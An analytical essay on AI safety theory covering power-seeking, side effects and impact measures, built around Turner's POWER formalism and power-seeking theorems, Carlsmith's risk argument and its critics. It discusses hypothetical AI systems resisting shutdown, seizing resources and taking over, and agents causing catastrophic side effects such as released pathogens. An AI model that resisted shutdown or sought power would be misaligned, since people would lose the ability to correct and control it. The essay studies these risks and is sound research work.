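# Catastrophic side effects, power-seeking and the design of impact measures

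## What power, power-seeking and side effects mean

AI safety researchers study, among other things, two ways a capable AI system could do great harm. The system might seek power, gathering money, computers or control over institutions because these help with nearly any goal, and people might lose their say over the future as a result. It might also cause side effects, damaging things its designers never thought to mention when they set its goal. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed preventing side effects with *impact measures*, which are penalties that designers add to a system's goal so that the system does its job without changing the world much.

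Alex Turner, who devised one of the better-known impact measures, conjectured in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that goals at odds with human interests tend to end in catastrophe because they give an agent an incentive to seek power. One kind of case is a problem for this conjecture. Suppose an AI system runs a biology laboratory, and its goal is to finish as many experiments as it can. It skips a slow decontamination step, a virus gets out and most people die. The system has no more money or influence than before, and with nobody left to repair its equipment it can probably do less. Whether it was seeking power depends on which of several reasonable definitions of power-seeking we use.

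### Goals and how well an agent can achieve them

An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with a kitchen, a living room and an open staircase. The robot's *state* is the situation it is in, which can be in the kitchen, in the living room or at the bottom of the stairs. Its *actions* in either room are to stay, cross into the other room or drive off the top step. It cannot climb back up. A *reward function* is a rule that defines the agent's goal by giving a number to each state or action. Here it might give 1 for every minute in the kitchen and 0 for every minute elsewhere. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "cross if in the living room, otherwise stay".

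The *discount factor*, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later reward. At 0.9, a point of reward one minute from now counts for 0.9, and a point two minutes from now counts for 0.81. An agent with a discount factor near 1 gives substantial weight to rewards far in the future.

*Optimal value* is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from a given state onward. If the robot is already in the kitchen, it can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on forever, which comes to 10. From the living room it gets nothing in the first minute and then 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 9. From the bottom of the stairs it can get nothing. Turner calls this quantity *attainable utility*. It depends on the goal. If the reward function gave 1 for every minute at the bottom of the stairs, the fallen robot would have an attainable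 utility of 10.

### POWER

Attainable utility measures an agent's ability to achieve one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to measure its ability to achieve goals in general, following philosophers who think of power as the ability to achieve a range of ends. They averaged attainable utility over many possible goals and made two corrections. They called the result POWER:

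POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, V(s) is the optimal value of that state for the goal R, and R(s) is the reward for being in the state now. To calculate power, we find the most reward the agent could collect from s onward for each goal, subtract the present reward, average over all the goals, and rescale. The formula excludes the present reward because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into something like a reward per step. Without it, the sum would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

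For the vacuum cleaner's kitchen goal, the optimal value is 10 in the kitchen and 9 in the living room. The first correction, subtracting the present reward, makes both values 9. The second, multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9 here, makes both 1. A value of 1 in both rooms seems right, since the robot can spend every future minute in the kitchen whichever room it starts in.

To average over goals, we give each of the three states a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. From either room the robot can move to whichever state has the highest reward and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the highest of the three rewards, which is 3/4. At the bottom of the stairs it can only get the reward of that state, so its POWER is 1/2. Turner and colleagues worked out similar figures for a small network of states. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state with one alternative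 where the agent can remain has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent can only visit the alternative and must come straight back, the POWER is between the two.

In the formal sense, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. An action can therefore be called power-seeking only relative to a named alternative. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner seeks more POWER by staying in the kitchen than by driving off the top step, although staying put is not power-hungry in the ordinary sense. Because the definition compares possible futures with each other and not with the agent's present position, an agent can lose POWER and still have sought it, if its other options would have left it with even less.

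POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal on the list rewards only lying at the bottom of the stairs, then the bottom of the stairs has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues answered this with a symmetry argument. Suppose one state offers a copy of every worthwhile option that another state offers, plus others. For any list of goals that favours the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards between the two sets of options gives a list that favours the state with more. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the state with more options as favour the other. This argument counts all rearrangements equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some goals may be more likely than others in practice.

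The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. There is a policy by which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore defined a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent starts out ignorant and acts at random, then learns how to reach three final states, and later all five. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its power in this sense rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6. Its surroundings stay the same, but for an agent with limited knowledge, learning more is a real gain in ability.

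### Three senses of power and three tests for seeking it

POWER captures one everyday sense of "power", the ability to achieve many different goals. Money is the usual example of something that gives this ability. Turner pointed out on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that the French *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

People also use "power" for the ability to achieve one's own goal. This is the agent's attainable utility for its assigned reward function, and it can move in the opposite direction from POWER. If somebody carries the vacuum cleaner from the living room to the kitchen and locks it in permanently, the vacuum cleaner's attainable utility for the kitchen goal rises from 9 to 10, while its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

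Power can also mean power over other people, which is the subject of most worries about AI takeover. We can learn little about this from an agent's own abilities until we know how they affect everyone else's. Filan gave the example of someone who invents the computer and sells copies, so that both the inventor and the customers can do more. Turner replied that he had no formal account of such cases, but he expected that people already compete for power hard enough that most straightforward ways of getting more would mean taking it from somebody. I find no proof of this in the 2019 paper either, where Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others.

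In ordinary use, power-seeking means choosing an action because it leaves the agent more able to achieve goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on this test of motive in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, where he worries that capable agents will gain and keep power because it helps them pursue their objectives. Under the formal definition, motive doesn't matter, and an action is power-seeking if it leaves the agent more able to achieve goals than the alternative would. A third test is whether the action caused other people to lose control.

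The tests can disagree even in a small office. Imagine a cleaning robot there and a master key:

- The key falls off a desk and sticks to the robot's magnetic base. The robot can now open every door, and the staff have spare keys. Its ability rose, but it did not choose this and nobody lost anything.
- The robot forces open the key cabinet because a master key would let it clean more rooms. The cabinet is empty. The motive was there, and neither the robot's ability nor anyone else's changed.
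- The robot mops carelessly and shorts out the electronic locks, so that the staff cannot get into their offices and neither can the robot. People lost control, while the robot gained nothing and was not trying to.

The case of the laboratory that released a virus is similar to that of the flooded locks. The system did not seek power by motive or by result, so only its effect on others could make it a power-seeker. But a catastrophe is an event that destroys most people's ability to get what they want. If that loss were enough for power-seeking, every catastrophe that an AI caused would involve power-seeking by definition, and Turner's conjecture would be trivially true. The conjecture is informative only if power-seeking is defined by motive or result. Result is easier to check, because judging motive requires knowing why a system acted as it did.

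### Side effects

A side effect is a change to the world that an agent did not need to make to achieve its objective, as DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna described it in an interview on AXRP. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room has caused a side effect because it could have gone round the vase, whereas breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect because there is no other way to make one. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, Leike and colleagues put special weight on effects that are hard or impossible to reverse.

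An agent can cause side effects without having a bad motive or foreseeing them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, traced many side effects to gaps in the agent's model of its surroundings, which are inevitable in any complex setting. Side effects also don't usually make an agent more powerful. In an example from Turner and colleagues, breaking a vase strictly reduces the agent's options, so under their formal measure, POWER, the agent seeks more power by leaving the vase whole.

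### Why anyone wants an impact measure

Side effects first became a concern because nobody can write down a complete goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the room. A goal that covers only part of the world is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so an agent that pursues it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

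With more capable systems the list of exceptions gets longer. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, noted that an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or rid a patient of cancer by killing her. One can add "and don't kill anyone", then "and don't imprison people", then something about happiness and free will, and each increase in the system's reach calls for more clauses. They proposed to ask for low impact in general instead. Their agent maximises

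U = u − μR

where u is the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. Krakovna and colleagues used the same form. Suppose going round the vase costs the robot 0.1 in reward and breaking it costs 0.5 in penalty. The robot goes round. If the omelette is worth 10 and the eggs cost 1.5 in penalty, it breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette.

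Setting μ is harder than the example suggests. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that as designers lower μ, a system might jump from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe range in between. Turner worries that even with a good measure, competition would give firms reasons to allow their systems a bit more impact than their rivals do.

The penalty also needs a *baseline*, the course of events against which it compares the agent's effects. The simplest choice is the state of the world at the start, but this works badly when the world changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy environment in which a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Since eating the sushi is irreversible, a penalty for departing from the starting state can give an agent a reason to take the food away.

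Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the beginning removes that incentive but creates another. In a second toy world, the agent must rescue a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. This gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt to smash after collecting its reward. A *stepwise* baseline avoids this by comparing, at each step, with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It handles delayed harm poorly unless designers project forward what happens with and without that action.

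The hardest part is deciding what counts as a large deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein observed that every action changes the position of countless particles, and that what matters is "no important impact". Importance seems to depend on what people care about. Krakovna said on AXRP that she thought an impact measure probably could not be both useful and free of human values. She hoped, more modestly, that a general rule against large effects might be easier to specify than everything people want. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) described the aim as getting an agent to do its task and "do nothing else".

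Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, tracks changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of goals. Filan asked him why it tracks the robot's abilities rather than the owner's, since a broken vase is the owner's loss. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify, and that they can stand in for the owner's as long as people can correct the robot and it stays able to do what they want. This substitution is weakest when a system cannot or will not accept correction.

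Amodei and colleagues also considered a penalty on influence. They would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never used the water. An existing measure called *empowerment* quantifies influence as the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. But a penalty on empowerment can miss large impacts, because empowerment measures control. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. The penalty could even encourage an agent to destroy a vase, because that removes the option of breaking it later.

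Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats impact and power-seeking as two technical problems. A robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge is an example of the first, and an agent that takes resources from people is an example of the second. Turner thought power-seeking mattered far more for very capable systems. He said on the podcast AXRP that the biggest loss would come from an AI taking power. He thought there was some chance that penalizing large increases in an agent's ability to pursue its main goal could work, though he doubted that a clean version of this penalty existed. The penalty would not apply to a system that let a virus escape and gained nothing by it.

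## Two accounts of why most goals would end in catastrophe

A penalty on gaining power would miss the escaped virus. How much that matters depends on why a badly chosen goal would lead to catastrophe. On the power-based account, nearly any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gain power, and people lose out when it gains power. On the impact-based account, an agent that pursues nearly any goal hard enough will make enormous changes to the world, and people can't survive most enormous changes. Many writers use both explanations without separating them, because both are true in the standard stories about AI takeover.

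### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The clearest statement of the power-based account is Turner's conjecture in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of ..." Turner defines an aligned goal as a reward function whose optimal policies all do what people want, counting only policies that remain optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future. The conjecture covers a single capable AI acting in a complicated world with other agents in it, so a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is not a counterexample.

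Turner derived the conjecture from two claims:

- As long as people still have control over the future, they have not suffered a catastrophe, because their long-term prospects of getting what they want are still reasonably good.
- Realistically, agents only have an incentive to take that control from people in order to gain power for their own goals.

Turner defended the claim about control against the worry that human values are fragile. In the usual illustration, a mind that shares all our values except our dislike of boredom fills the universe with one wonderful experience, replayed forever. Turner replied that people's ability to get what they want is much less fragile than this suggests. Given energy, time, labour and competence, people can build a better future, and something bad in one place doesn't stop them from improving things in another. By contrast, an agent that values only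 universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe would lose everything it values if anyone tied one. Human preferences don't seem to contain conditions like that.

In a comment on the essay, Martín Soto was less sure. He wrote that people care so much about extreme suffering that an event like the Holocaust could outweigh a great deal of later good. If he is right, an event can be terrible even if people keep control of the future. Such an event isn't a catastrophe in the conjecture's sense, so the conjecture doesn't cover everything we would want to prevent.

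The claim about incentives has a wider gap, because it covers only agents that take control from people. People can also lose control of the future without anyone taking it, for instance if an epidemic kills most of them.

Turner allowed for exceptions. A goal for which doing nothing is the best policy is unaligned but harmless, although another commenter pointed out that doing nothing is no good in a system meant to deflect asteroids. A goal of harming people is catastrophic for reasons unrelated to power. And an AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war. Turner's answer to such cases was that the conjecture is about what makes catastrophic policies optimal, which he thought was usually the benefits of power. Few goals reward starting a nuclear war by mismanaging a grid, but a great many reward gaining control of resources. This seems right, but it limits the conjecture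 to what goals reward, so the conjecture doesn't cover accidents caused by an agent that pursues its goal imperfectly.

### Would an agent that didn't seek power be safe?

The conjecture interests designers of impact measures because it seems to suggest that penalizing an agent for gaining power would be enough to prevent catastrophes. If catastrophes come from power-seeking, an agent with no reason to seek power should cause none.

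Joe Collman, another commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, used an analogy to show that this does not follow from Turner's wording. People teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, which kills them before anything else does. They would still tend to die if they had oxygen, because the moon also has almost no air pressure.

Collman thought Turner meant the stronger claim that, for any goal that doesn't value harm in itself, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. He suggested making this the official version. He worried that readers would otherwise accept the weak claim and then draw conclusions that need the strong one.

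Even the strong version doesn't fully support the inference, because adding a penalty changes the agent's goal. Before the penalty, the best policy may have been to seize the power stations. With the penalty, the agent looks for the best policy among those that gain it little power. That policy might be harmful too, in a way that didn't matter while seizing the power stations was the better option. A designer therefore also needs to show that, among policies that gain little power, the ones that score best on the task are safe. Turner's two claims don't establish this, so it would need a separate argument about how much damage an agent could benefit from doing with the abilities it already has.

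### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build such systems that don't tend to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's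 long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. Carlsmith treats them all as ways of gaining or keeping power, which he thinks is almost by definition useful for achieving objectives.

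Carlsmith also discusses harmful behaviour that involves no power-seeking. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system doesn't break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers come to remove it. Carlsmith therefore thinks it poses no threat to the entire future. He argues that the power the system already has limits the damage, and that the system won't try to keep that power when people step in. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. He compares it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist being cleaned up.

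Both reasons are good ones for a power grid, but they are less reassuring for a system to which people have already given a great deal of power, because the limit on the damage is then very high. They also assume that stopping the system stops the harm. Carlsmith notes this difficulty in a footnote, where he says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined microscopic machines that endlessly copy themselves) are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is. He sets them aside because they lack intelligence and agency, but a pathogen can keep spreading without either after someone switches off the laboratory's computer.

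Carlsmith claims less than Turner does. He calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, but he treats power-seeking and catastrophe as separate ideas. In a footnote, he considers using "catastrophic" as his test for the behaviour he worries about, and rejects it partly because he sees no clear reason why catastrophic behaviour would imply power-seeking.

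### Enormous changes as the common cause

On the impact-based account, people die because an agent pursuing its goal destroys, as a side effect, the conditions they need to survive. Human life depends on a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, working farms and much else. A goal that includes none of these gives an agent no reason to preserve them, and an agent that maximizes one quantity is likely to push many others to extremes.

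Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one such catastrophe, *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal and humanity loses its future as a side effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the point in 2008, in a much-repeated remark that an AI need not hate people to harm them, because they consist of atoms it could use for something else. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligent AI would most likely wipe out humanity without malice, while pursuing strange goals of its own.

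On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described the account in terms of impact measures. In the classic story, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the earth into paperclips. Krakovna called this conversion a side effect of pursuing the goal, and she thought many of the feared catastrophes could be seen in the same way. Her description does not fit well with her definition of a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective, because making as many paperclips as possible requires using up the earth. The conversion is a side effect only relative to what the designers intended, which was presumably a reasonable supply of paperclips. So an impact measure for such an agent has to limit how far the agent pursues its goal, as well as what it damages along the way.

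Stuart Russell's example of a cancer cure, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates the two accounts better than the paperclip example does. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest way to test millions of untried compounds. The system might need power to do this, but the trials themselves cause the harm, and a system that already had access to everyone's water supply could run them without gaining more power.

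*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes both accounts among three possible routes from a power-seeking AI to catastrophe. First, humanity might lose its power to the AI, which could be catastrophic in itself. Second, the AI might use its power to achieve a final goal that is catastrophic for people, such as converting all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Third, its means of getting power might include killing or enslaving everybody who could threaten it. The paperclip example belongs to the impact-based account, except that in Tarsney's version the AI first gains the power that makes the conversion possible.

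### Where the accounts agree and where they part

Both accounts predict harm when an agent and people need the same resources. Turner imagined two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for gaining power. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete, like two people who each want to drink all the coffee. Most of what Ogre might want to do requires resources that Giant is guarding, so Ogre gains by overthrowing Giant. Turner thought the same reasoning applies to most agents, including those that want power only as a means to other goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expect conflict with humans to take two forms. AI systems might disempower people to stop them from interfering, and might seize resources that people rely on.

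AI agents have learned to compete for resources in at least one simple setting. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The ramp was of no direct use to the hiders, who took control of it because the seekers needed it. Carlsmith warns that the simulation is very simple and that the researchers seem to have set it up to see whether tool use would emerge, so it shows only that the incentive to compete for resources can shape behaviour when circumstances favour it.

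In cases like this, a single event is both the agent's gain and the other side's loss. Penalizing the agent for either gaining power or changing the world would discourage it.

The two accounts differ on harm that doesn't benefit the agent. For example, an AI that runs chemical plants might release their waste into the sea and kill the fish, though killing them doesn't increase production. The impact-based account easily explains this, since a goal about production doesn't include protecting fish. A defender of the power-based account can answer that poisoning a whole ocean would take many plants, and that an AI could only come to control that many by seeking power.

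The point about scale is fair, but people might give a system that reach themselves. Bales and colleagues note that humans may voluntarily give up significant power to capable systems because the systems are useful, and they mention militaries that put AI in control of drones. A company could also put one system in charge of all its plants. The system could then do enormous harm without having sought any power, and a penalty on gaining power would have nothing to penalize.

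### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues gave the power-based account mathematical support by proving a set of results about optimal policies, usually called the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad restates the two main ones. The first is the symmetry result for POWER, which favours states with more options. The second is about what agents would do, and an example with eight states makes it easier to follow.

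An agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown. Another leads left, into a room with an entrance and two further states. The third leads right, into a similar room that gives the agent slightly more choice about where to stay. Once the agent leaves the junction, it can never return.

A goal that rewards just one of the eight states has eight versions, one for each state. Three put the reward in the left room and make going left optimal, three put it in the right room and make going right optimal, and only one puts it on shutdown and makes shutting down optimal. In the eighth, the reward is on the junction, and all three exits are equally good.

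Turner and colleagues proved that this holds much more widely. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach, and one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other. Then, for any starting goal or mixture of possible goals, at least as many relabelled versions favour the region with more options as favour the region with fewer. This is true for every discount factor below 1. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no way out, so nearly any alternative offers at least as many options, and most relabelled goals favour avoiding shutdown.

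The result is important because it does not depend on human-like instincts. Some researchers had dismissed the fear of power-seeking AI as a projection of human psychology onto machines, but Turner and colleagues showed that the tendency to seek power can arise from the layout of an environment. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents which care a great deal about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

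The theorems also don't measure harm. Each state has only a reward for the agent, so the count would be the same whether the room on the right stood for a thriving city or for a dead planet with one working computer. The theorems support the claim that agents have reasons to keep their options open, but they don't directly support the claim that people suffer when agents do so, which Turner's conjecture also needs.

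A similar count could support the impact-based account. If a goal ranks a million possible states of the world and we shuffle the ranking, the present state will rank first in about one shuffle in a million. Most of the shuffled goals would therefore favour changing the world, at least for an agent with the means to do so. This argument is much simpler than the proofs of Turner and colleagues, but it has the same weakness, because designers don't choose goals by shuffling.

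### What the critics say

Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence have shown something much weaker than they need. Power can be useful for many of an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, because the agent has other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with much of what he wants to do, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. The argument for existential risk needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

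Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems in particular. The most basic is that they are about the wrong step. Resisting shutdown explains why people couldn't just turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to do so.

In his second objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep and from which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most relabelled goals favour entering it. A defender could accept this, but then designers can remove the danger by offering the agent a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states shouldn't matter, which also undermines the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

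This weakens the counting argument more than it weakens the informal case for power-seeking, which never depended on counting states. An agent that wants something in the outside world, such as clean rooms or proofs of theorems, can get no more of it in Dreamland than when switched off, so it has the same reason to avoid both.

The third objection is that relabelled goals matter only if an agent's designers could easily have given it one by mistake. Take an agent that values permanent shutdown at 3, the two far states of the left room at 2, those of the right room at 1, and everything else at 0. It shuts itself down. Most shuffled versions of its values would have it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Likewise, a system with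 reasonable training and some capacity to learn values may not have come close to having one of the shuffled versions.

Thorstad offers evidence that such a capacity already exists. He gave Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best available, and it listed sensible strategies and refused to consider infecting everybody with tumours. This suggests that a language model will not read an instruction as literally as the AI in the thought experiment does. The result is weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, because a system can describe the right choice and still fail to make it.

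In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test whether an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He found no such leaning towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If he is right about resources, this is a serious problem for Turner's conjecture, since competition for resources is its main route to catastrophe. Even the preference for having more choices later may not be bad for humanity. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

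Bales and colleagues reply that Gallow's negative results assume an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, which no real AI's will be. Gallow's random agents also have unrelated feelings about similar worlds, so one might love a world with a billion paperclips and loathe a world with a billion and one. An agent that people train to do useful work will probably value similar outcomes similarly, and then the same money or computing power could help it towards all of them. But if we consider only goals that designers might plausibly produce, Turner and colleagues can no longer rely on counting all relabelled goals either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even the bias towards preserving one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

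### When power-seeking is worth it

Tarsney agrees with Thorstad and Gallow that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals, but he set out to defend as much of the claim as he could. The earlier theorems assume agents that add up discounted rewards over time in rather special environments. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he assigns values to the outcomes at random, favouring no outcome in advance and excluding no pattern of values.

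He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power, though to different degrees. He also proves that in many situations no suitable definition ranks all the agent's options, so we can't use the general tendency to seek power to predict what the agent will do. The tendency is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

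Carlsmith has moved in the same direction. In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he writes that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An AI can have some reason to seek power even if doing so isn't its best option overall. He compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal ten million dollars from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

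These considerations matter much less to an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find some method that it didn't object to. A slight preference for controlling the world might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature was written with this extreme case in mind, and he finds the case worryingly plausible but avoidable.

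The power-based account is therefore strongest for agents that could already take over. For less capable agents, how much gaining power would help depends on the details, and many might do best by carrying on with their work. The impact-based account has no similar limit, because an agent can do careless harm without having a plan that is worth its risks. The agent only needs to be capable of the damage and have a goal that ignores it.

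### Reward functions and trained systems

In making his conjecture, Turner assumed that a reward function describes what an agent wants. He now calls this a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works.

Turner's point is about *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes as a result. He says that in many cases a reward mainly determines how strongly an experience alters the system. It reinforces whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and these need not include a desire for reward. Similarly, a person who learned good manners through praise may stay polite when nobody is there to praise them.

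Thorstad gives an example of how a trained system's behaviour can drift from its reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value collecting keys for its own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The optimal policy for its reward function was to open chests, so a prediction based on the reward function would have been wrong.

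The theorems are still correct, since they concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues said from the start that they expected later work to extend their theory to systems that learn. But the conjecture is also about optimal policies, and training may not produce one. A trained system might seek power when its reward function provides little incentive for it, or never consider seeking power when it would have gained from doing so.

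The same uncertainty affects impact measures, because designers usually put the penalty into the reward function. An agent that maximised its reward would weigh the penalty in every decision. But in a trained system, the penalty only shapes the habits it forms during training, so a system that has learned to step around vases may not have learned anything about viruses.

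## An agent that turns the world into paperclips

Most stories about a paperclip-making AI include a takeover, so it is unclear whether people die because the agent gained power or because it used up the planet. In January 2021, a user called Chantiel described to Turner a version in which the agent uses up the planet and probably becomes weaker by doing so. Their exchange is in the comments on jsalvatier's *Open & Welcome Thread* (2021), a page for questions and introductions on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue.

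### Chantiel's exchange with Turner

Chantiel began the conversation by asking how an agent could get anything done if, as Turner had proposed, it was penalized for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. An agent rewarded for making paperclips, for example, can't make one in a single step. All it can do at first is start moving its arm towards some wire. This earns no reward yet but makes the agent more able to make paperclips later, so it is penalized and might do better by sitting still.

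Turner replied that an optimal agent adds up reward over time, so it can take a step that earns nothing now if the step leads to enough reward later. But he agreed that his equation penalized the agent for moving towards its objective, which he called weird. He had come to prefer a penalty on the agent's average gain in ability across many goals.

He intended the equation to make the agent carry out plans with its "current level of resources" and receive a serious penalty for gaining more. He compared the agent to someone standing 1,050 feet above sea level who may only walk on land between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. They can explore a good deal of country, but they can't climb a mountain. Turner was pessimistic that any simple equation would capture this.

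Chantiel found the distinction between gaining and using resources helpful, but pointed out that an agent can "still wreak havoc without getting resources" if it uses the ones it has destructively. In Turner's comparison, a limit on altitude doesn't stop the walker from setting fire to the woods at 1,050 feet. Turner referred Chantiel to his conjecture that catastrophes tend to come from power-seeking.

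Chantiel agreed that power-seeking is a large part of what makes intelligent agents dangerous, but offered two possible exceptions, without being sure that either was realistic. In one, an agent that wants a pile of paperclips builds microscopic machines that copy themselves. It doesn't care enough to spend time on a way to stop the copying, so the machines accidentally consume the world.

In the other, the agent wants the whole world to become paperclips and builds machines to do exactly that. Chantiel gave several reasons to doubt that this would increase its power:

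1. An agent that can easily work out how to build such machines is already very powerful, and building them doesn't seem to add much.
2. The agent wouldn't necessarily control the machines after releasing them. They would serve its present goal and no other.
3. If the material for the machines is scarce, using it up prevents the agent from making other things.
4. Once the world is paperclips, the agent has only paperclips to work with, which could make it "pretty weak".

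Chantiel didn't know whether Turner would count this as seeking power, but thought it would not register as an increase in Turner's impact equation. Turner did not answer in the thread.

### Gaining resources and using them

An older thought experiment, mentioned by Turner and colleagues, illustrates the distinction. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The outcome is as bad for people as the paperclip-maker's, but it leaves the agent much better able to pursue other goals. If the agent later wanted to design aircraft or predict the weather, a planet of computers would help, while a planet of paperclips would be almost useless.

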